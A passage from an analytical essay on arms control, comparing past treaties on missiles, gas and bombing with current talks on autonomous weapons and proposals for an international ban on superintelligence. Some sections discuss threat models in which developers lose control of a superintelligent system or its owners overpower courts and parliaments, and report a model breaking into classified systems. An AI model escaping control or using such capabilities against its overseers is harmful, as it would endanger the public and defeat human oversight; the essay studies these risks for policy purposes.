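However, the treaty left substitutes legal. Both countries could still put missiles with these ranges on ships, submarines and aircraft, and they kept intercontinental missiles that could hit the same cities. A defender of the necessity version can therefore argue that the banned missiles had added little to either arsenal.

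Russia's later behaviour suggests that ships and aircraft were not adequate substitutes for ground-launched missiles. In 2007 Russia began to complain that the treaty left China free to build the missiles, and in 2012 Russian tests of banned missiles came to light. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. With adequate substitutes, Russia would have had little reason to break the treaty.

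Both countries apparently complied with the treaty for about 25 years. If that counts as success, even though the ban wasn't permanent, the treaty is a counterexample to the claim that only weapons with low military utility can be banned successfully.

### New START and its expiry

For decades the United States and Russia also limited the long-range nuclear weapons at the centre of their defence plans. The last of these agreements, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Aftermath*. The two countries exchanged data and inspected each other's forces, but the treaty omitted the round-the-clock monitoring of missile factories that an earlier agreement had allowed.

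These limits survived for a while without inspections. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both countries said they would keep to the limits. American officials later judged from intelligence that Russia had not gone far above them, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. This shows that outsiders can still roughly count such large weapons without inspections, though with less certainty.

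The restraint may not have required much sacrifice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had planned their new weapons assuming that neither would exceed the limits. They would also have needed months or years to add warheads to many of their missiles.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the New START limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that no negotiations followed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump asked for a new treaty instead of an extension, according to *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

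If both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely, but expects each country to assume the worst about the other now that it has less information.

The American government wants any new agreement to include China, which is expanding its nuclear arsenal. China has objected that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable for the dialogue.

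Trump said on the day of the summit that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. He said that a country needs only "about ten", but that deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him. The comment was offhand, but if he meant it, he thinks most American warheads add almost nothing and still finds them difficult to give up. This suggests that low perceived utility isn't always enough to secure even a limit on numbers.

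Worries about countries outside the agreement helped end all three of these nuclear-era treaties. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control was much easier during the Cold War because there were only two great powers. Once other countries mattered more, a weapon became useful for reasons unrelated to the treaty partner, and the partner's restraint was no longer enough reason to limit it.

### Balloons and submarines

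The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons lasted only five years. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify its renewal in 1907, when aircraft looked more promising. The ban had therefore failed before the First World War began, and neither declaration bound Germany during its airship raids, although Scharre and Lamberth describe the raids as defying both. A separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns did apply, but it also failed.

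Submarine warfare supports the argument from utility even more clearly. The old rules of naval war required German submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, which exposed the submarines to attack. The rules also required them to get each ship's crew to safety, but a submarine has no room for another crew. Britain made compliance even harder by arming its merchant ships and telling them to fire on pursuing submarines.

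Germany did limit its submarine attacks when it feared the consequences. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans, American protests persuaded Germany to restrict such attacks. It abandoned the restrictions in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States entered the war that April.

Governments reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936 anyway. In September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them, but he loosened the order within weeks. The United States, which had protested strongly in the previous war, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

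### The bombing of cities

City bombing fits the argument from utility less well. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany immediately bombed Polish cities, arguing that Warsaw had defences and that the law protected only undefended cities. Poland could hardly strike back. Britain could, and Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets there.

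On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. Each government believed it was responding to the other's escalation.

The bombing had not proved effective by then, and Scharre and Lamberth consider it largely ineffective even afterwards. By British estimates, bombing destroyed at least 40 per cent of more than 20 German cities, but civilian morale did not collapse. Before the war, the head of the British air force had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. Commanders who believed such claims would have thought bombing useful, so perceived utility may explain more than real utility does.

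The same governments held back gas while they destroyed each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth again point to simplicity to explain the difference. An army either uses gas or doesn't, but a bomb that misses a factory and hits a house may be an accident or a deliberate attack. Leaders could also lock up gas, whereas bomber crews were over enemy territory every night.

Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied how states followed the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A rule that is easy to break by accident is therefore likely to fail even if neither government wants it to.

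### How value and outcome compare

The estimates of value in this table are rough, and several depend partly on hindsight.

| Weapon or practice | Main limit | Value to the states concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Rule on use, 1925 | Moderate when only one side has it | Mostly held in the Second World War; failed against weaker enemies |
| Chemical weapons | Ban with inspections, 1993 | Low for major powers, higher for some others | Still in force; Syria violated it |
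| Biological weapons | Ban without inspections, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Still in force; the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Large warships | Ceiling, 1922 | High | Lasted 14 years |
| Missile defences | Ceiling, 1972 | Uncertain | Lasted 30 years |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Two-country ban, 1987 | Fairly high, with some substitutes | Lasted about 31 years; Russia violated it |
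| Long-range nuclear weapons | Ceiling, 2011 | Very high | Lasted 15 years |
| Bombs dropped from balloons | Temporary ban, 1899 and 1907 | Unknown at first, then rising | Major powers refused to renew it |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Rules on use | High | Collapsed in both world wars |
| Bombing of cities | Rules on use | High in theory, low in practice | Collapsed in 1940 |

Low military utility is not necessary for arms control in general, since states have limited battleships and nuclear missiles, which they valued highly. Nobody has clearly refuted the claim that it is necessary for a permanent ban. The chemical weapons ban comes close to refuting it, but the ban's largest members had other means of retaliation and thought gas had limited value.

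The selection version also fails as a general rule. The states that agreed to limit large warships, missile defences and intermediate-range missiles were the main holders of those weapons, and an agreement among other states would have been pointless.

The evidence best supports the weaker claim that weapons bans tend to succeed when the weapons have low military utility. The bans still in force cover weapons that at least some major powers thought they could do without, while the limits on more valuable weapons have all ended. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of utility, because the rules that collapsed fastest governed conduct during war, whereas the naval and missile treaties limited what a few countries built in peacetime, which is easier to observe.

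A ban meant to be permanent may not last. The ban on intermediate-range missiles was meant to be permanent, but it ended after slightly more time than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has lasted so far. The Washington naval treaty and New START had expiry dates from the start. Governments may find it easier to limit a weapon they value if they can reconsider later, but their rivals then know when the restraint could end.

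## What states expect to gain from autonomous weapons and advanced AI

Governments knew fairly well how militarily useful battleships and nuclear missiles were when they agreed to limit them. With AI, they have to rely on forecasts and a few years of wartime experience. Autonomous weapons are the closest existing test, because states have discussed limiting them for more than a decade while armies learned how useful they are.

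### What armed forces want from autonomy

Rosert and Sauer describe several military advantages that supporters of autonomous weapons claim. The most important is speed, because a weapon that chooses its own targets avoids the delay of waiting for a human command. It also needs no radio link, so it can keep working when an enemy jams the signal. It needs fewer people, which makes it cheaper to run and lets an army field more weapons than it has operators. Supporters also expect machines to be more precise than soldiers.

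The best lawful alternative to an autonomous drone is usually the same drone with a person approving each attack, so the utility of autonomy is only what an army gains by removing that person. With a good radio link and few targets, that gain may be close to nothing. The gain is large when the link fails, when there are more drones than operators, or when an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. Some defensive systems have fired at such missiles automatically for decades.

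Armies also have partial substitutes for autonomous weapons. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that a pilot controls through a thin fibre-optic cable. An enemy can't jam the cable, but it limits the drone's range.

### Use in current wars

Armed forces have used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). There is less evidence of full autonomy. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, cites press reports of early use in Ukraine. Rosert and Sauer also classify the Harpy, a munition that circles an area until it finds a target, as fully autonomous.

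Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, warns against confusing software that helps people find targets with weapons that attack without human approval. This distinction matters because the wars show that armies value AI that assists an operator, but provide much less evidence about the value of removing the operator.

American forces used the AI company Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds, according to a Washington Post report cited in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). Many people can check targets at the same time, but the faster software finds them, the more human checks slow the process and the stronger the temptation to skip them. The number of targets doesn't measure how much the attacks achieved.

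### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and CCW members started discussing autonomous weapons the following year. They held three informal meetings of experts, then set up a formal expert group, which has met since 2017. For years the group could only discuss the subject and report back.

In 2023 CCW members asked the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair produced a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said this text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that the number had risen to more than 70.

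*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who said in September 2026 that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. InternetUA reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the text at the end of that month's session. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The American and Russian delegates removed requirements that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably, that armies take ethics into account, and that a person review AI-chosen targets before an attack.

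The text was not binding, and several of the provisions that US diplomats deleted resemble ones in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). This overlap suggests that the United States objected less to the conduct the text required than to other countries having a say in it. But President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June, so his administration may have wanted to drop those rules at home too.

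### The November 2026 Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went into the conference proposing 25 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador in charge of the issue suggested finishing in 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, which Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, takes as a sign of broad support for international controls.

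The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran until early on 21 November. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of the protocol made one concession after another over the last two days to keep the two countries on board. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

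The final decision gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding, so any member can still block a binding result. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

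| What they wanted | States | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| A binding protocol | The seven sponsors and most other CCW members | The laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets |
| Negotiations that leave the legal force open | Britain, France, Germany | A middle position between the two camps |
| No binding rules | United States, Russia, Israel, India, Turkey | Existing humanitarian law is enough |

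Sources differ on how many countries support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Edwards gives the campaign's figure of 130, while Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure of 98 from the middle of the conference. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. China's position is harder to classify because since 2018 it has seemed to favour banning the use of these weapons but not their development.

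In a working paper of 4 November, quoted by Edwards, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules on autonomous weapons faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that joined. It also denied that anyone had shown the weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. American diplomats had just helped to delete the requirement of reliability, which weakens that last argument. The United States did not argue that it needed the weapons to win wars. Russia was more direct about its interests, arguing in a 2024 paper, which it cited again at the conference, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

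The split between opponents and sponsors broadly fits the selection version, since the main opponents are large military powers and none of the seven sponsors is. But military utility can't fully explain the result, because the consensus rule allowed two determined states to stop a treaty, however little the weapon mattered to everyone else. The opponents might also resist binding rules on any new weapon, useful or not. That is unlikely for the United States, which accepted a CCW protocol on blinding lasers.

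### Crootof's traits, eleven years on

In 2015 Crootof judged autonomous weapons against the 12 traits she thought made a successful ban more likely. Most of her judgments still hold.

| Trait that favours a ban | Her view in 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | No, uniquely effective in some situations | Still no |
| Other means available | Not where people can't survive or react in time | Partly, since remote control works unless the link fails |
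| Familiar | No | Somewhat more familiar |
| Covered by earlier rules | No | Only by general humanitarian law |
| Unlikely to disrupt | No | Still no |
| Not yet in service | No, already in use | In wider use |
| Causes needless suffering | Not necessarily | Unchanged |
| Inherently indiscriminate | No | Disputed |
| Public concern | Yes | Yes |
| Committed states | Most developers uninterested or opposed | Many more supporters, but leading developers still opposed |
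| Clear, narrow scope | No agreed definition | A common working definition, but no agreed limits |
| Violations detectable | Extremely difficult | Still extremely difficult |

The biggest change is in the number of committed states. Only 30 CCW members supported a ban in early 2020, while 98 countries now support or would consider binding rules. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large increase. However, Crootof originally listed commitment from the relevant states, and that has changed much less.

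The definition of autonomy has also improved. Rosert and Sauer describe how CCW members came to treat it as the ability to select and attack targets without human intervention, an idea taken from American doctrine. States now know roughly what they are discussing, but they still disagree about how much human control a lawful weapon needs, which a treaty would have to settle.

Crootof's judgment that autonomous weapons were entirely novel was doubtful even in 2015, because armies already had automatic defences. Her point about violations looks stronger now, because the same drone may fly under a pilot's control at one time and choose its own targets at another, and an outside observer could not tell which it was doing.

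She also recommended the kind of expert group that the CCW later created, and expected that states might regulate weapons they would not prohibit, as they had with nuclear weapons. That expectation has so far been too hopeful. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed rules on how armies should use autonomous weapons, although the rules would have left the weapons legal.

### Why the landmine campaign is a poor model

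Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers, and found that campaigners had copied a strategy that did not fit. The earlier campaigners could show the public a recognisable weapon and the injuries it caused, which were lost limbs from landmines and blindness from lasers. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no photographs of victims and no single object to condemn. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction.

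Campaigners also argued that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer think relying on this argument was risky because better technology might prove it wrong. The United States now argues in its working paper that autonomy already makes attacks safer for civilians.

They recommend three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Campaigners should also ask for a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, which avoids having to define a forbidden class of weapon. Finally, they should press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which its founding treaty allows, although members have always insisted on consensus.

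The talks have partly tested this advice. The United States and Russia struck an ethical provision and a human check on targets from the September draft. Better arguments evidently weren't enough to win over states that expect to gain from the weapons. The change in voting rules remains untried, but it seems to matter most, judging by the November conference. The change would have produced a mandate for a treaty there, though the main military powers would probably have refused to join the treaty.

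In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because the cause had too few supporters and no leading state. They estimated that a separate treaty would need support from about a third of all states, including influential ones. Ninety-eight states is about half, and the seven sponsors could provide the kind of leadership that Canada gave on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, so a separate treaty looks more feasible now than in 2020. It would have to rely on stigma to influence the United States and Russia, but stigma works poorly when nobody can see whether a weapon complies with the rule.

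### What governments expect from advanced AI

The White House hopes to gain much more from AI than autonomous weapons. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) predicts that the country with the largest AI industry and user base will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI not fully doing what its makers intend).

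China's published plans put more weight on the economy. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council aimed for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party also called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces, along with defences against them.

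Governments write such plans partly to attract investors and impress rivals, so spending is a useful check on them. Early in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to invest more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres for AI. That is more than twice what the nine nuclear-armed states spent on nuclear weapons in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models had by then been growing more than fourfold a year for over a decade.

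Private spending on AI mainly shows that companies expect commercial returns, and investors can be wrong. It is weak evidence of AI's military value. But it does mean that a government giving up advanced AI would lose large potential commercial gains as well as a weapon.

### Economic gain, military gain and fear of a rival

These expectations combine three motives, which affect a state's willingness to accept a ban in different ways.

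The economic gains a state expects from AI mostly don't depend on its rival lacking it. If AI makes Chinese factories more productive, American hospitals can still use it. In the two-state model of a weapons ban, such gains add to b, the benefit a state gets regardless of what its rival has. If b outweighs the shared costs and dangers, neither state wants a ban. Landmines had no economic value, so governments did not have to give up such gains to ban them.

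Some of the economic gain, however, comes from being ahead of other states, for example by setting technical standards or dominating a market. A government that cares mainly about leading would lose less from a ban that also stopped its competitors.

Military gains depend more on what the enemy has. Software that plans operations faster than the enemy can is less of an advantage once the enemy has it too. This kind of relative advantage does not rule out a ban, but it makes secret cheating more tempting.

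A government that expects little benefit from advanced AI may still pursue it for fear that a rival will develop it first. Hegseth's warning about moving too slowly seems to reflect this fear, since slowness is mainly dangerous if a rival is faster. A ban that reliably stopped the rival would remove the fear, but no ban could replace the lost economic gain. The prospects for an agreement are therefore better than governments' rhetoric suggests if they pursue advanced AI chiefly out of fear of each other, and worse if they pursue it chiefly for growth.

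### Comparison with landmines

| Part of utility | Anti-personnel landmines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Infantry crossing mined ground | Intelligence, planning, cyber attack, logistics and weapons design |
| Ability to decide a war | None found in the Red Cross study's 26 conflicts | Unproven, but some governments expect it |
| Lawful substitutes | Fences, patrols, hand-fired Claymores | More staff and older software, which are slower |
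| Enemies it works against | Mainly attackers on foot | Almost any |
| Relative advantage | Small, because mines work whether or not the attacker has them | Possibly large |
| Value in peacetime | Guarding borders and bases | Large and mostly civilian |

Advanced AI is well ahead of landmines on nearly every row, but much of its column is based on expectation, while the landmine column is based on experience from decades of war. The row on substitutes also depends on what a treaty would forbid. If states gave up only systems more capable than today's, they could use today's AI instead and would lose only the additional capability.

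### Why general-purpose technology is hard to renounce

Economists call technologies such as electricity and computers general-purpose because they are useful across most of the economy and keep leading to new inventions. Such technologies have defenders in many parts of society. When governments banned landmines, they had to overrule some officers and a few manufacturers, but businesses, hospitals, universities and ordinary users would have reason to oppose a ban on advanced AI.

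The military and civilian versions can also be the same product. Anthropic's chatbot, which reportedly helped to choose targets in Iran, also writes software and answers questions for the public. An inspector would learn little about such a system's purpose by examining it. The inspector would have to see how an army used it, which armies want to hide. This is why Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into their "dead zone" for arms control.

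States can ban one use of a technology without giving up its other uses. The blinding-laser protocol left every other laser legal. The chemical weapons treaty lets factories make chlorine for water treatment but forbids armies to use it as a weapon. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi took a small step of this kind with AI by agreeing that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can check that the other is complying.

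Banning a single use of a technology works best when the harm comes from how people use the technology. It does not help if the danger lies in a system's general abilities, which the system would have whatever its owner built it for. Autonomous weapons suggest that even the easier case may be difficult. They are a single military use with a working definition, yet after 13 years of campaigning, states have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

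### If the gains are uncertain or slow

Sceptics think governments expect too much of AI, or expect it too soon. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

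Acemoglu's figure depends on which tasks AI could do profitably, and AI can do far more now than when he made the estimate. The argument about slow adoption is harder to dismiss, because it concerns organisations more than technology. Armies have particular reasons to be slow. They need systems that work in untested conditions against enemies trying to deceive them, and they have to retrain officers and rewrite doctrine before new tools make much difference. But war can greatly speed up adoption, as drones in Ukraine have shown.

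As with earlier weapons, uncertainty about AI's value could make a ban easier, because companies and armies have not yet organized themselves around the technology. If no government knows who would lead, each also has reason to fear losing the race.

But uncertainty also gives states a reason to keep their options open, because wrongly giving up AI could do them much more harm than wrongly giving up landmines. An official might think there is only a one in ten chance that AI will ever give a country a decisive military advantage, and still oppose a ban that a rival could secretly break, because even a small chance of defeat is serious. Similar doubts about landmines favoured a ban, since an army that wrongly gave them up risked losing only the few hours by which mines could delay an attack. Scepticism about AI's value therefore does less to make a ban acceptable than scepticism about mines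 did, unless the ban comes with reliable verification.

A temporary limit could satisfy governments that want to keep their options open, because they could reconsider once they knew more. But the states that turn out to be ahead might then refuse to renew it, as France and Germany did with the ban on dropping explosives from balloons.

The autonomous weapons talks suggest that states find it hard to restrict a weapon while its future is still uncertain. When the talks began, many governments regarded the weapons as speculative and saw no urgency. By the time a majority wanted to negotiate, armies were using related systems in several wars and the United States was hardening its position.

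## Whether states would accept limits on advanced AI

The talks on autonomous weapons stalled over a single military use of AI. A limit on advanced AI would require governments to give up economic growth as well as weapons. But how much they would give up depends on the proposal. Some proposals would ban only superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields), which no state has. Others would stop companies from training large new models of any kind, and the most modest would ban a few dangerous uses.

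### The case that the leaders would stay out

Pessimists point to the nuclear ban, which the nine nuclear-armed states refused to join because they thought their weapons indispensable. Advanced AI could also bring the leading states large gains, some of which depend on staying ahead of rivals. They conclude that the United States and China would stay out of a treaty limiting it, leaving the treaty to bind mainly countries that weren't building such systems anyway.

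Some Americans go further and want their country to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites several. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

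The military value of advanced AI became easier to see in 2026. That April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Such a break-in could frighten a government into wanting limits, but it also shows that the model might be able to do the same to a rival.

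The nuclear powers' refusal to disarm is weaker evidence about a ban on superintelligence than it seems, because they already had the weapons and had built their war plans around them. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the promise most states made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. However, many of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, whereas under a complete ban no state would have an ally with superintelligence. The United States and China are also the two countries most able to build it, so they would give up more than most members of the treaty did.

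A ban on more advanced AI could leave today's models legal, so hospitals and factories could keep the AI they already use. People who doubt that states would accept limits tend to treat AI as a single thing, without separating today's models from more advanced ones.

### A weapon that might not obey its owner

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main premises of the argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. They argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

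One danger of developing advanced AI is war, because a system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten that rival's survival. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories before anyone finished the system. Secrecy could stop the rival from stealing the research and erasing the leader's advantage, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

Another danger is losing control of the system. AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it improved so suddenly that other countries had no time to catch up. Such a leap would also leave the developers very little time to work out how to control the system.

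Even a controllable AI system could destroy the political order that its owners meant to defend, because whoever commanded a system able to defeat any army could probably also overpower their own country's courts and parliament.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0. That would make restraint best whatever the rival did, so they presumably intended the payoffs given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

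Katzke and Futerman claim that a "non-negligible" probability of war, lost control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer mutual restraint. This holds only if the dangers outweigh the gain from being the only owner of superintelligence, which someone who wants to race values far more than mutual restraint. A probability can be non-negligible and still be too low to outweigh that gain.

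States may reject limits on advanced AI even if they fear losing control of it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build it, since 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

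A treaty could reverse that decision. If verification cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back. But a government that put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent would want to be almost certain that its rival was complying. The governments most confident in their own engineers would therefore be the hardest to satisfy, and the example leaves out anything they might hope to gain.

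The political danger is also unlikely to restrain everyone. It gives citizens of a democracy good reason to oppose a race, but the few officials who would control the system might welcome the power.

### How dangerous governments would have to think it

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban by saying, "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity." If superintelligence were certain to kill its makers, it would have negative military utility, and no sane government would want it. But "could" covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty, and governments already accept some risk of catastrophe, for example by keeping nuclear weapons.

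*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless government might go ahead with advanced AI if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It argues that these odds are wrong because nobody is close to knowing how to control such a system, and that leaders who understood this would want a treaty to protect their own lives.

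Most published estimates are much closer to 5 per cent than to certainty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, collect several of them:

- Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent.
- In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.
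- Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, has said 20 per cent.
- Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong.

Amodei's company nevertheless builds some of the most powerful models in the world, so believing in a serious risk of catastrophe is not always enough to make someone stop first. He might still support a treaty, since a developer may keep going only because it expects others to. Elon Musk has given that reason for taking part.

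Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that a 10 per cent risk of extinction should be enough for governments to act. They point out that regulators impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is only partly fair, because a country that stops AI development alone might give its rival a military lead, which making reactors safer doesn't do.

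A government might also agree that nobody can control superintelligence today but expect its own laboratories to solve the problem. It would then have reason to accept a short pause, preferably one that ended when its own scientists were ready. A permanent ban, or one that lasted until a rival agreed to lift it, would be much less attractive.

The argument that superintelligence has negative value holds if governments consider the danger great enough, and most evidently don't. Beliefs can change quickly, as they did about landmines between 1994 and 1997. But campaigners against landmines could show governments people who had lost their legs. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, similar evidence would come too late.

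### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and press every other country to join. The agreement has to be global because pausing alone would give the United States only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

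The main limits apply to training, the process of building a model's abilities from data. They count the arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Legal only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
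| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Legal without approval |
| Running existing models | Legal, but large groups of chips need monitoring |
| AI for particular tasks, such as medicine or driving | Legal and encouraged, with possible exemptions from the limits |
| Research on more powerful general-purpose AI or more efficient AI chips | Forbidden or closely supervised |

Companies had already trained models with more computation than the upper limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Companies could keep selling access to these models but couldn't train better ones. Although the draft's stated target is superintelligence, it would halt most progress in general-purpose AI.

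The limits are so low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. A ban on superintelligence alone would require states to give up little at present, but inspectors couldn't tell when someone was about to break it. They could count chips and operations, but states would have to give up a great deal to accept a limit on those.

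The ban on research is probably the most unusual term. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Without a ban on research, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would sacrifice useful inventions and America's technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. In his talk, Scher compared AI with the chemicals that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The first figure is the size of a market and the second is a company's share value, but governments would clearly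 be giving up much more with AI. Industry also found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

### How states would check on each other

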